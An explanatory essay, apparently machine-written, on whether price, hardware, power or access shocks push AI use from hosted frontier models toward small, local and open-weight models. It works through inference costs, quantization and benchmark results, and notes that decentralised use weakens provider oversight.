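# Do economic and resource shocks shift AI use from frontier systems to many small models?

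## Model size, where a model runs and who controls it

A language model is a program that produces text, computer code or instructions to other software, one fragment at a time. Frontier models are the most capable ones available at a given time, so which models qualify changes quickly as new ones come out. Most people use these models over the internet, and the models run in data centers owned by their developers or by cloud companies. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that frontier models in central data centers handle most queries, and studies how much of that work personal computers could take over.

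Much of the oversight of AI depends on that arrangement. A company that runs a model can see what users ask of it, refuse requests, close accounts and keep records for investigators. A government that wants to regulate the strongest systems has to deal with only a few firms. All of this gets harder if users go elsewhere, which they have reason to do because frontier models are expensive, the chips and electricity behind them can run short, and access can end suddenly. Do such shocks move AI use from frontier systems to many small, cheap models, some of them on users' own machines, and what happens to oversight if they do?

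*Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) gives figures from Vercel, a company whose gateway forwards software developers' requests to many different models. Models that anyone can download carried 7% of the gateway's traffic in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026. This is almost certainly not a move to small models on laptops, because requests that pass through a gateway normally go to a data center, and some downloadable models are among the largest in existence. The figures show whose models Vercel's customers use, but they give very little information about the size of those models and none about what people run at home.

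### The basic terms

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. Companies charge by the million tokens, and they charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input). Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, found that almost all of the nine companies selling a new model from the Chinese company Z.ai charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. Running a trained model to produce tokens is called inference, while training is the process of making the model.

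Training produces a long list of numbers called the model's parameters, or weights. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which the parameters sit in separate blocks and a small component picks a few blocks for each token. The parameters used to produce a given token are called the active parameters. Saad-Falcon and colleagues explain that the number of active parameters drives the power and time a query takes, while the total number determines how much storage the model needs.

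The name of Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, released on December 4, 2026, indicates 35 billion total parameters and about 3 billion active ones. Each token goes through 8 of 256 expert blocks plus one that all tokens share, according to Faisal (2026), in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*. However, the model's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, kept by Alibaba's model team, Qwen, lists 57 billion parameters. Most of the difference is probably a set of about 20.5 billion parameters that represent short runs of tokens, which Faisal counts separately from the 35 billion "main" ones.

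Quantization shrinks a model by storing each parameter with fewer bits. At 16 bits each, 27 billion parameters take up 54 gigabytes; at 4 bits, they take up 13.5. Actual files are somewhat larger because the usual formats keep some parts at higher precision. *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* (Migdał, 2026) tests this on an Alibaba model of that size. The full version took up 55 gigabytes, too much for most consumer hardware, while the 4-bit version took up 17 and fit on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Migdał ran several versions on graduate-level science questions, a test of following instructions and 89 programming tasks, and found no real loss at 4 bits. At 2 bits, the science and programming scores fell. At 1 bit, the model did about as well on the science questions as guessing. These results suggest that a model can shrink by about two thirds with little loss in performance,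 but that much further compression damages it. Three benchmarks can't rule out losses on other tasks at 4 bits.

Quantization also makes parameter count a poor guide to memory use. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly four times as many as Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Yet their downloads are almost the same size, at 1.56 terabytes for Kimi K3 and 1.51 for GLM-5.2 by Willison's figures. That works out at roughly 4.5 bits per parameter for Kimi K3 and 16 for GLM-5.2.

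An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters private. Open-weight models vary widely in size, and Gillin puts the range at under 1 billion to nearly 3 trillion parameters. They are not necessarily open source in the strict sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it covers came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI asks for.

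An agent is a model that takes actions through software tools over many steps, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. The operator is the person or organization that sets it to work, and a provider is a company that runs models for others, whether or not it developed them. The agent's software and its model can run on different machines. The position paper *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) describes a typical arrangement in which the agent sends its requests to a model in a central data center. So a "local agent" may be just a program on a laptop that calls a hosted model, in which case the provider still receives every request.

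### Three separate choices

Talk of "small local models" conflates how large a model is, where it runs and who controls its weights. These often go together but don't have to.

Take size. A useful definition starts from the machine: a small model fits on one consumer or workstation computer and answers one user at a usable speed. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* has nearly the same definition, and as of 2025 its authors were comfortable counting most models under 10 billion parameters as small. Saad-Falcon and colleagues draw the line at 20 billion active parameters, which lets in much bigger files. Their "local" models include OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which has 120 billion parameters in total and, with 4-bit parameters, fits into the 128 gigabytes of memory of a high-end Apple desktop. Somebody who reads that "small models" can do this or that should therefore ask which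 cutoff the study used. The same model can be small by one and large by another. (Size is also not independence. Many small models learned from the outputs of stronger ones, a practice known as distillation.)

Where a model runs is a separate question from its size. A hosted model runs in a company's data center, and users reach it over the internet. A local model runs on hardware that the user or the user's organization controls, such as a phone or a bank's own servers. In *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, Matsuoka (2026) distinguishes metered inference, which a provider bills for, from inference on owned hardware, which is "invisible to providers". Matsuoka uses the distinction to forecast revenue, but it matters at least as much for oversight, since a company can hardly monitor inference that runs on other people's hardware.

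Control over a model depends on who holds its weights. If only the developer has them, it can change the model, restrict it or switch it off for everybody. Once the developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies, though it may keep some legal control through the license. The Kimi K3 license, quoted by Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, requires companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before any commercial use if their revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $20 million over twelve months. This binds a cloud company that has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but such terms would do little to restrain someone running the model at home. Z.ai and Alibaba released GLM-5.2 and Qwen4-35B-A3B under the MIT and Apache 2.0 licenses respectively, which impose almost no conditions.

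Four examples cover the main combinations.

| Model | Size | Where it runs | Who controls the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Undisclosed, presumably very large | Hosted | Anthropic |
| GPT-4o mini | Undisclosed, presumably small | Hosted | OpenAI |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion parameters, 40 billion active | Hosted, by a choice of providers | Anyone with a copy |
| Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits | 27 billion parameters | A laptop | Anyone with a copy |

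Claude Fable 5 is a familiar example of a large closed model that users can only rent. Its list price is $50 per million output tokens, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). The table includes "presumably" because developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so outsiders infer size from price and speed.

GPT-4o mini, from 2024, is an older example of a cheap closed model. *Intelligence per Watt* used it for a typical task, sorting the study's million or so queries by occupation. People outside OpenAI can only guess whether it would fit on a laptop, but that hardly matters for oversight because none of them has the model's weights.

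GLM-5.2 is open-weight but very large. Matsuoka estimates that it fills about 750 gigabytes of memory when stored at 8 bits per parameter, or roughly the memory of ten Nvidia H100 data-center chips. A university or a large company could own that much hardware, but almost nobody else would, so most users rent the model from a provider, much as they would rent Claude. Very large open-weight models also come from outside China. The French company Mistral published the weights of a model with 1 trillion parameters in October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

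Qwen3.8-27B is a typical example of "local AI". *Qwen3.8*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that publishes quantized models, lists a Mac with 24 gigabytes of memory as enough for the 4-bit version. The newer Qwen4-35B-A3B runs on a single consumer graphics card once quantized, according to 凤凰网's *阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026).

A developer can appear in more than one row of this table. Alibaba sells its flagship Qwen4-Max only through its own cloud, Faisal reports, while anyone can download the smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B. Alibaba's previous generation included an open-weight model with 2.4 trillion parameters, which takes up 4.9 terabytes at full precision, according to Unsloth. The same model can also run in different places. The Hugging Face page for Qwen4-35B-A3B has instructions for running it on Hugging Face's computers or on one's own. Users can choose where to run an open-weight model, while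 closed-weight models nearly always run in a data center.

Suppose a firm finds Claude Fable 5 too expensive. It could switch to a cheaper closed model from the same developer, which would change only the model's size. It could rent GLM-5.2 from a cloud company, which would change who controls the weights, but the model would still be huge and run in a data center. Or it could put Qwen3.8-27B on its employees' laptops, which would change the model's size, where it runs and who controls it. Only the laptop option would prevent every provider from seeing the firm's requests, though a newspaper might report any of the three as a move away from the frontier.

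### Two meanings of "swarm"

The phrase "many small models" has a second ambiguity, which the word "swarm" makes worse. Sometimes "swarm" means several models, or several copies of one model, that a single operator coordinates on a single task. Product descriptions use the word in this sense. All Things How's *Kimi K2.6*, an article on an earlier Moonshot AI model, lists "agent swarms" among the model's target uses. Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters, so the members of such a swarm need not be small. They can also differ from one another. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* outlines a system in which a large model directs the work and calls on a small one for subordinate jobs. Routing is similar, except that a program sends each request to the cheapest model predicted to handle it.

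In its other sense, a swarm is the population of all models in use across many unconnected operators. It grows because thousands of people separately download a file, without anyone coordinating them or choosing the population's size. The Hugging Face study that 凤凰网 summarizes counted more than 170,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. Such a population can be very large but not very diverse, since its models share an ancestor and may well share its flaws.

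For oversight, the difference between a group and a population is whether anyone could shut the whole thing down. A group has an operator who can stop it and answer for what it did, and if its models are hosted, the provider may also notice a burst of related activity from one account. A population has no such operator. The concern with a group is how much one operator could achieve by adding more copies, while with a population it is how to find the one operator in a hundred thousand who is doing harm. A shock could increase either without increasing the other. Cheaper tokens might let one company run fifty agents instead of five in the same data center, while a ban on a popular hosted model might move its users to hundreds of unconnected machines.

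### Four kinds of shock

A shock here is a sudden change in price, competition, supply or access that users did not plan for. Four kinds of shock could plausibly push people toward small models, though there are counterarguments in each case.

When a company's AI bill jumps, or a rival provider offers something nearly as good for a fraction of the price, the obvious response is to switch to a cheaper model. But competition also forces frontier developers to cut their own prices, which would pull users back to frontier systems.

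Chip and memory shortages can affect laptops as well as data centers. They make data centers more expensive to build, which seems to favor whoever needs less hardware. But a data center can spread the cost of each chip over many requests by processing them at once (batching), while a laptop has one user and is idle most of the time.

Limits on electricity supply are often local. A new data center may need as much power as a town and wait years for a grid connection, while a laptop can use an existing wall outlet. This doesn't mean that a thousand laptops would use less electricity than a data center to produce the same answers.

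Loss of access is the most direct of the four. It happens when a developer withdraws a model, a provider closes an account, a government bans sales to a country, or a service goes down. A lower price doesn't help a user who has lost access, but a downloaded model keeps working if the user already has the file and a machine that can run it.

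## The cost of running a model in a data center and on a local machine

To compare a rented model with one on a laptop, the price per token and the price of the computer have to be converted to the same unit, the cost of producing a token. That cost depends mainly on how fast a machine can read its memory and how many users share the machine.

### Why memory speed limits token production

A model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. It then generates the answer one token at a time (decoding), and for every new token the chip has to read all the active parameters from memory. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, estimate that decoding takes about two arithmetic operations per byte read, and find that it uses only a single-digit percentage of a data-center chip's arithmetic capacity. Doubling the chip's arithmetic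 power without changing its memory would therefore hardly speed up decoding.

For a single user, the maximum speed in tokens per second is the memory bandwidth (bytes read per second) divided by the bytes read per token. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, all of which the chip must read to produce one token. The chip also reads the key-value cache, a stored record of the conversation so far, but this usually adds little. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) puts the parameters' share of memory traffic at 90% to 99% in typical workloads.

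### Dollars per petabyte

Since decoding is mostly a matter of moving bytes, Matsuoka prices it in dollars per petabyte (a million gigabytes) read from memory:

Cost per petabyte = [P × k / (8,760 × T) + (W / 1,000) × PUE × c + o] / (B × η × 3.6)

The numerator is the chip's cost per hour, and the denominator is the number of petabytes it reads in that hour. These are the terms, with Matsuoka's values for an older Nvidia chip that is already paid off and for a new one bought in 2026.

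| Term | Meaning | H100, paid off | GB300, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Purchase price of the chip | (already paid) | $55,000 |
| k | Multiplier for chassis, networking and building | (already paid) | 1.5 |
| T | Years over which the owner spreads the purchase | (already paid) | 4 |
| W | Power draw in watts | 700 | 1,400 |
| PUE | Total site power divided by computer power | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| c | Electricity price per kilowatt-hour | $0.08 | $0.08 |
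| o | Staff, network and maintenance per hour | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| B | Peak memory bandwidth in terabytes per second | 3.35 | 8 |
| η | Share of that bandwidth the chip achieves | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Result | Cost per petabyte | $0.054 | $0.174 |

The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and the 3.6 converts terabytes per second into petabytes per hour. For the H100, electricity costs about 7 cents an hour and operations cost 25 cents. The chip reads about 6 petabytes an hour, which gives the 5.4 cents per petabyte.

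The first term in the numerator is the cost of buying the hardware, which full cost includes but marginal cost does not. Buying a chip makes sense only if the expected revenue is above its full cost. After that, the chip is worth running as long as each petabyte earns more than its marginal cost, which is why owners of older chips can undercut newcomers. The difference between full and marginal cost matters even more for a laptop.

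### A worked example

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. If it has 20 billion parameters at 8 bits each, the chip reads 20 gigabytes per token, or 20 petabytes per million tokens. When the paid-off H100 serves one user at a time, it generates about 84 tokens a second, and a million tokens cost about $1.07. The same million tokens cost $3.47 on the new GB300.

The accuracy of these figures depends on the assumed η. Chen (2026) measured η in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters serving one user. In the main test, an H100 reached only 27% of its peak bandwidth, while an L4, a cheaper Nvidia chip with less than a tenth of the bandwidth, reached 81%. Part of the reason is that the computer's main processor takes time to start each of the many small computations needed to generate a token, and on a fast chip this delay takes up a large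 share of the total time. When Chen removed most of the delay, the H100 became 26% faster and the L4 only 3% faster.

At 27%, the worked example would cost $1.98 instead of $1.07, but Chen used fairly basic software. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on an H100 with vLLM, a popular program for serving models, and got 140 tokens a second with one request at a time. If each parameter took up the usual 16 bits, the chip was reaching about two thirds of its peak. Matsuoka's 50% therefore looks reasonable as a middle value, but the $1.07 could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

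### Sharing each read

If 16 users send requests at the same time, the chip reads the 20 gigabytes once and produces 16 tokens, one for each user. The cost per million tokens falls from $1.07 to about 7 cents, and in this simplified calculation nobody gets slower answers.

Verma's measurements come fairly close to this. They are based on a price of $4 an hour for an H100, which is a rental rate and is therefore much higher than Matsuoka's marginal cost.

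| Requests at once | Tokens per second | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | $7.96 |
| 8 | 947 | $1.17 |
| 32 | 3,377 | $0.33 |
| 128 | 10,230 | $0.11 |
| Continuous | 17,686 | $0.06 |

Going from 1 request to 32 made tokens 24 times cheaper, while the reported latency rose only from 1.83 to 2.13 seconds. With continuous batching (the last row), where the software lets in new requests as soon as others finish, the reported latency was 6.54 seconds. All the requests in this test arrived together, so these times don't measure how long users of a live service would wait.

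Sharing has limits, however, and the simple calculation leaves out three of them.

Yuan and Long estimate that about 148 simultaneous users fully occupy an H100's arithmetic units if the model is dense and its parameters take 4 bits each. Beyond that point, more users no longer make each token much cheaper.

A second limit is the stored context. Each request has its own, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, and the chip must read it again at every step, so batching doesn't reduce the amount of context read per request. In long conversations, the stored context can be as large as the model or larger. *BOOST* (2026) reports 1 gigabyte per user for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with a 32,000-token context. If each of the 16 requests above carried 1 gigabyte, the chip would read 36 gigabytes per step instead of 20, and a million tokens would cost 12 cents instead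 of 7. Stored context also takes up memory. In Verma's setup, an H100 running a 14-billion-parameter model had space for 119 requests of about 2,000 tokens each, but only 7 of about 33,000. Agents tend to build up long contexts, so they probably benefit less from batching than short chats do.

The third complication is the mixture-of-experts design, which reduces the memory read per token for a lone user but makes those reads harder to share among users. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. In each layer, a token goes through 8 of 256 expert blocks, and two users' tokens mostly go through different ones. Yuan and Long calculate that the 4-bit version reads 18.5 gigabytes per token for a lone user. With two users, it reads 14.5 gigabytes per token, whereas a dense model starting from the same 18.5 would read 9.25. If tokens picked their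 experts at random, 16 requests would use about 102 blocks in each layer, or 6.4 per token, which is only slightly better than the 8 a lone user needs. With a thousand requests, the chips would read all 256 blocks, but only about a quarter of a block per token.

Large mixture-of-experts models are therefore cheap to run only for providers with many customers. By Yuan and Long's estimate, DeepSeek R1 costs about $21 per million output tokens on a machine with eight H100s and 16 users, and $0.26 on a cluster of 96 H100s with thousands of users. Their paper argues for a low-cost chip from Skymizer, which gives them a reason to emphasize the weaknesses of small GPU installations, but the gap is about 80-fold and would probably still be large after allowing for bias. A firm that downloads a very large open-weight model and runs it for a few dozen employees should expect to pay far more per token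 than a big provider.

### The same model on a laptop

Apple (2024) advertised its M4 Max laptop chip with up to 546 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, about a sixth of the H100's. Dividing that by 20 gigabytes gives a ceiling of about 27 tokens a second for the dense model in the example. If the laptop achieved 81% of its peak, as Chen's slower chip did, it would produce 22 tokens a second. Either speed is fast enough for a person reading the output as it appears (Yuan and Long consider 6 tokens a second slower than reading speed), but a long agent task would be slow.

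The 16-inch laptop with this chip started at $3,499, according to RedShark News' *M4 MacBook Pro finally breaks cover adds M4 Max chip*. The chip's memory bandwidth is given as "up to" 546 GB/s, so the cheapest version may be slower, and $3,499 is a lower bound on the price of a laptop with the full bandwidth. Spread over four years, as in Matsuoka's formula, that price is 10 cents an hour. At 27 tokens a second, generating a million tokens takes a little over ten hours, so the hardware costs about $1.02 per million tokens if the laptop runs continuously.

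Electricity adds to the cost. If the laptop draws 100 watts while it answers, which is a guess, a million tokens use about one kilowatt-hour. At $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, the rate in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025), that costs the owner about 15 cents.

| Machine running the 20-billion-parameter model | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| Paid-off H100, one user at a time | $1.07 |
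| Paid-off H100, 16 users at once | $0.07 |
| New GB300, 16 users at once | $0.22 |
| Laptop bought for the purpose, always in use | $1.17 |
| Laptop bought for the purpose, in use 5% of the time | $20.47 |
| Laptop the user owns anyway | $0.15 |

A laptop that runs around the clock costs about as much per token as a paid-off H100 with a single user, so the data center's advantage in this example comes almost entirely from sharing each GPU among many users. The laptop's March 2026 successor has almost exactly the same hardware cost per token, based on the memory bandwidth of up to 614 gigabytes per second and the starting price of $3,899 listed in Tom's Guide's *New MacBook Pro M5 Pro and M5 Max announced*.

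The 5% case is closer to how people use computers, but it probably still overestimates their use. Five percent of a day is 72 minutes of continuous text generation, or about 118,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Few people would read that much in a day. An agent working overnight could easily generate more, so unattended work is the strongest reason to buy a machine specifically for running a model.

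For someone who already has the laptop, the only cost is electricity. At 15 cents per million tokens, that is still more than the 7 cents of a well-shared H100, but the price a provider charges also has to cover idle hours, staff and profit. With a mixture-of-experts model that has 3 billion active parameters, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same laptop has to read only about 3 gigabytes per token at 8 bits. It could in theory generate up to 180 tokens a second, for 2 or 3 cents of electricity per million. A lone user gets the full benefit of this design if the whole model fits in the laptop's memory.

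These sums leave out the time it takes to set up and maintain a local model, and an hour of a professional's time costs more than the electricity for a hundred million tokens.

### Idle hardware

An idle data-center chip is as wasteful as an idle laptop and costs much more. Matsuoka warns that cost per petabyte describes a fully loaded chip, and cites a finding that real costs on identical H100 hardware range from $0.21 to $15.25 per million output tokens. Patil (2026) reports that range in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, based on tests of three open-weight models at two levels of precision and between 1 and 200 requests a second.

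Matsuoka attributes the whole range to utilization and request rate, which is not quite right, because the two ends also differ in model, precision and number of chips. The $15.25 is for Mixtral 8x7B, a model with 47 billion parameters, at 16 bits on two H100s with one request a second. The $0.21 is for Qwen3-30B-A3B at 8 bits on a single H100 at full load. Patil says in *When “Cheaper” LLM Hosting Gets Expensive*, written for the insurer GEICO, that the range of more than 70 times includes different models. When only the load changed, the cost varied by a factor of 17.5 to 36.3, depending on the setup. On A100s, an older and cheaper chip, the factor was 7 to 11.4.

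For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits, a million output tokens cost $7.60 at one request a second, $0.79 at ten and $0.31 at full load. At one request a second, all the models that ran on one chip cost almost the same per token, because each produced about 256 tokens a second on a chip that costs $6.98 an hour. Patil assumes that another tenant rents the machine's second chip. Without one, the single-chip figures double. Full load also caused long delays. At 200 requests a second, the slowest 1% of requests waited more than seven seconds for the first token. When Patil required that wait to stay under 0.3 seconds and also limited the time between tokens, Llama's lowest cost rose to $0.37.

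One request a second, which Patil calls "near idle", amounts to 86,400 requests a day, more than many organizations would ever send. Suppose a hundred employees each send 50 requests a day and get 256-token answers. At Patil's rate, a dedicated H100 would cost about $168 a day and produce 1.28 million tokens. That is about $131 per million, more than twice the list price of output from Claude Fable 5. Such a firm would pay less if it rented a model by the token, because the provider could fill the chip with other customers' requests.

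The cost per token of purchased hardware also depends on how much it is used. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* describes running OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on two A100s, which cost $30,000 and produce 139 million tokens a month. At the stated speed of 220 tokens a second, that output takes 176 hours, or eight hours on each of 22 working days. Over four years, the hardware costs about $4.50 per million tokens. If employees kept the machine busy for only one of those eight hours each day, the hardware would cost about $36 per million.

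### The economic case for small models

The best-known economic argument for small models is in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, which a group at Nvidia published in June 2025. The paper argues that agents mostly do narrow, repetitive jobs, so paying for a large general model at every step is wasteful. Its central cost estimate is that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. Small models also need fewer chips working together, which simplifies maintenance, and developers can adapt them to a particular job with a few hours of computing.

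"Cheaper" here means less delay, less energy and fewer arithmetic operations. The paper doesn't give a figure in dollars, and its sources for the range are a survey and three web articles. The range is plausible for dense models, since a model with 70 to 175 billion parameters is 10 to 25 times as large as one with 7 billion and has to read 10 to 25 times as much data from memory. But it doesn't apply well to the large models of 2026. GLM-5.2, despite its size, uses only 40 billion parameters per token, about six times as many as a dense 7-billion model. In Patil's tests at full load and 8 bits, Qwen3-30B-A3B was slightly cheaper to serve than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, at $0.21 against $0.24, because it uses only 3 billion parameters per token.

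Verma compares the dollar cost of running three dense Qwen3 models, each on one H100, on a narrow task of 512 school mathematics problems. A thousand correct answers cost 2.5 cents with the 8-billion-parameter model, 3.2 cents with the 14-billion one and 12.9 cents with the 32-billion one. The smallest model got 92% right, and the other two about 95%. The largest model, four times the size of the smallest, therefore cost about five times as much per correct answer but was only about three percentage points more accurate on these easy problems. On problems that the small model mostly fails, the larger models could well be cheaper per correct answer. Outsiders can't calculate this cost for closed frontier models, because their developers publish prices but not the underlying costs.

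*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* also addresses the main objection, that economies of scale could outweigh the savings from small size. A provider can keep a general model's chips in use all day because the model serves every kind of request, while a specialized small model gets only the requests that suit it and its chip sits idle between them. Companies that run their own models also need equipment and skilled staff, which cost estimates often omit. The paper accepts this objection as a valid view and says "the jury is still out". It still predicts that small models will prevail, because newer software is better at dividing a cluster's capacity among many models and setting up the infrastructure is getting cheaper.

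Later measurements make the objection look stronger than the paper allows, at least for organizations with light traffic. In Patil's tests, going from full load to one request a second raised costs by a factor of 17.5 to 36.3, which is as large as the 10-to-30-fold saving the paper claims for small models. A company that replaces a busy hosted model with a small one on its own mostly idle server could easily end up paying more per token.

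The objection about idle hardware doesn't apply when a small model runs on shared hardware. A provider can host one small model for thousands of customers, who save money both because the model is small and because they share the hardware. Cost alone therefore gives most users a good reason to choose a smaller model but only a weak reason to run it themselves. The main exceptions are people who already own a suitable computer and organizations with enough steady work to keep a machine busy.

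## How much frontier work small models can do, alone and in groups

A model with cheap tokens saves money only if it can do the job. In the largest test of what small models can do, Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave about a million queries to more than 20 local models. The best single model was GPT-OSS-120B, which is large for a local model.

### A million single questions

The queries came from four collections. Half a million were real prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT (WildChat), and another half million were reasoning questions, mostly about science, mathematics and computing (NaturalReasoning). The rest were multiple-choice exam questions. MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options per question, supplied 12,000, and SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level fields, supplied 26,500. For each query, the model got one prompt and gave one answer.

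A local model succeeded on an exam question if it picked the right option. On the reasoning questions, a judge model compared its answer with a reference answer and marked it true or false. Chat prompts have no correct answer, so the judge compared each reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a large, strong open-weight model, and a win or tie counted as a success. The chat scores therefore involve no comparison with a closed frontier model.

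The best local model from 2023 succeeded 23.2% of the time, the best from 2024 48.7%, and GPT-OSS-120B, from 2025, 71.3%. Counting a query as answered if any of the local models got it right raises the figure to 88.7%. The 71.3% and 88.7% figures both appear to be plain averages over the four collections, which would give the 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions as much weight as the half million chat prompts.

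| Collection | GPT-OSS-120B | Best single closed model | At least one of 20+ local models |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 89.2% | 89.5% | 97.8% |
| NaturalReasoning | 65.0% | 82.9% | 88.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 78.3% | 87.4% | 92.4% |
| SuperGPQA | 55.3% | 66.5% | 77.0% |

The closed models were those of October 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On chat, the best local model practically matched the best of them, while GPT-5 got only 81.9%. GPT-5 is unlikely to be worse at everyday chat than a model that fits on a desktop computer, so most of the prompts were probably so easy that several models gave good replies and the judge's taste decided between them. The result is still encouraging for small models, because much of what people ask is easy. On the other three collections, GPT-OSS-120B trailed by 9 to 18 points.

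The field matters as much as the kind of question. At least one local model could handle about 99% of the chat prompts on architecture and engineering, but only about 41% of the reasoning questions in the same field.

### Why 88.7% is a best-of-many figure

The 88.7% is what a user would score with more than 20 models and perfect knowledge of which one to ask. Nobody has that knowledge, and having many models raises the score by itself. If twenty people each guessed at random on a ten-option MMLU-Pro question, the chance that all of them would miss is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12%, so at least one would be right 88% of the time. Real models don't guess at random, and many of their successes overlap, but the same effect raises their combined score.

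It also explains the study's odd result that the local models together beat the closed ones on three of the four collections. Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge that this is a selection effect, since they picked from more than 20 local models and only three closed ones. The comparison looks even more lopsided because they seem not to have chosen among the closed models per query at all. On those three collections, their scores for picking the best closed model per query are identical to those of the best single closed model.

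A smaller pool gives a more realistic estimate. With four models of 4 to 20 billion parameters and perfect selection, the study puts coverage at 80.7%. An appendix gives 98.4% for chat and 63.0% for reasoning, which average to exactly 80.7% and so probably describe the same pool. If so, the extra models added almost nothing on chat and 25 points on reasoning, where lucky hits are likelier. (The paper's tables don't fully agree with one another. One of them credits GPT-OSS-20B alone with 67.3% on the reasoning questions, so differences of a few points mean little.)

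In practice, a router has to choose a model before anyone knows which answer is right. The study simulates routers that choose correctly 60% or 80% of the time and finds that they would still save much of the energy and money. However, the simulation sends every misrouted query to the large cloud model, which keeps answer quality high. A real router can also send a query to a small model that gets it wrong.

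### The agent tests

Most commercial interest in AI is now in agents, and results on single questions are weak evidence of how well agents perform. An appendix to the study covers 165 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants that use tools, and 80 tasks from TerminalBench, in which an agent works at a computer's command line.

| Test and model | Apple M4 Max computer | Server with eight H100s |
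|---|---|---|
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.5 | 14.2% | 16.4% |
| GAIA, Qwen3-30B | 6.4% | 8.6% |
| TerminalBench, MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.5% | 39.7% |
| TerminalBench, GPT-OSS-120B | 28.2% | 30.4% |

Each row compares one open-weight model on two machines, with a quantized version on the Apple computer. The gap of about two points is within the margin of error, which suggests that a model loses little accuracy when moved to a desktop, although the desktop took roughly ten times as long. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the test a sanity check. It includes no closed model, so it can't show how far local agents fall short of frontier ones.

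GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on about 71% of single queries but on fewer than a third of the terminal tasks. The tests differ too much for a strict comparison, but a firm that relied on the 71% figure would overestimate how well local models could run its agents.

### How far small models trail the frontier

Using data up to August 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that models that can run on a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, the July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, close to the 52 that OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024. By August 2025, GPT-5 had scored 69.

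Epoch AI also warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. One example in Epoch's data is Phi-4, a Microsoft model with about 15 billion parameters, released in December 2024. It scored 57.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, ahead of the 54% scored by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024. On LMArena, where people compare answers without knowing which models wrote them, Phi-4 scored 1,258, below the 1,275 of the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Phi-4 was thus about six months behind the frontier on the science test and at least eighteen months behind in users' votes. Votes reward style as well as substance, but the one-year difference between these estimates is large enough to take seriously.

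Newer data from Epoch AI, which run to May 2026, show that the best open-weight models of any size have been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026. Epoch AI measures this with its own capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, and the average gap was 8 points. Most of these open models are far too big for a laptop. The data also include a hosted model that Epoch AI lists as Qwen 3.5 with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, which is small enough for a consumer graphics card once quantized. It scored 144.9 in February 2026, with a wide margin of error (141 to 151). OpenAI's o3 had reached 147.3 in April 2025, so the small model was at least ten months behind. GPT-5.5, released two months after the Qwen model, scored 158.2.

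On these figures, consumer-sized models still lag the frontier by 6 to 12 months, as they did in 2025, while the best large open-weight models trail by about half as much. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar lag for the large models. On its selection of agent benchmarks, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 within 4.8 months of the Claude model's release. Moonshot AI's larger Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on the benchmark composite, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software, but largely to benchmarks being a weak proxy for real work, since developers can train on tasks that closely mimic a public test. If that problem affects a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, it probably affects small ones at least as much.

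Whether a ten-month lag matters depends on the user. Someone who was happy with how the best model of early 2025 summarized reports can now do the same work with a small model on a graphics card. A firm that competes on the quality of its software or research can't settle for last year's model as easily.

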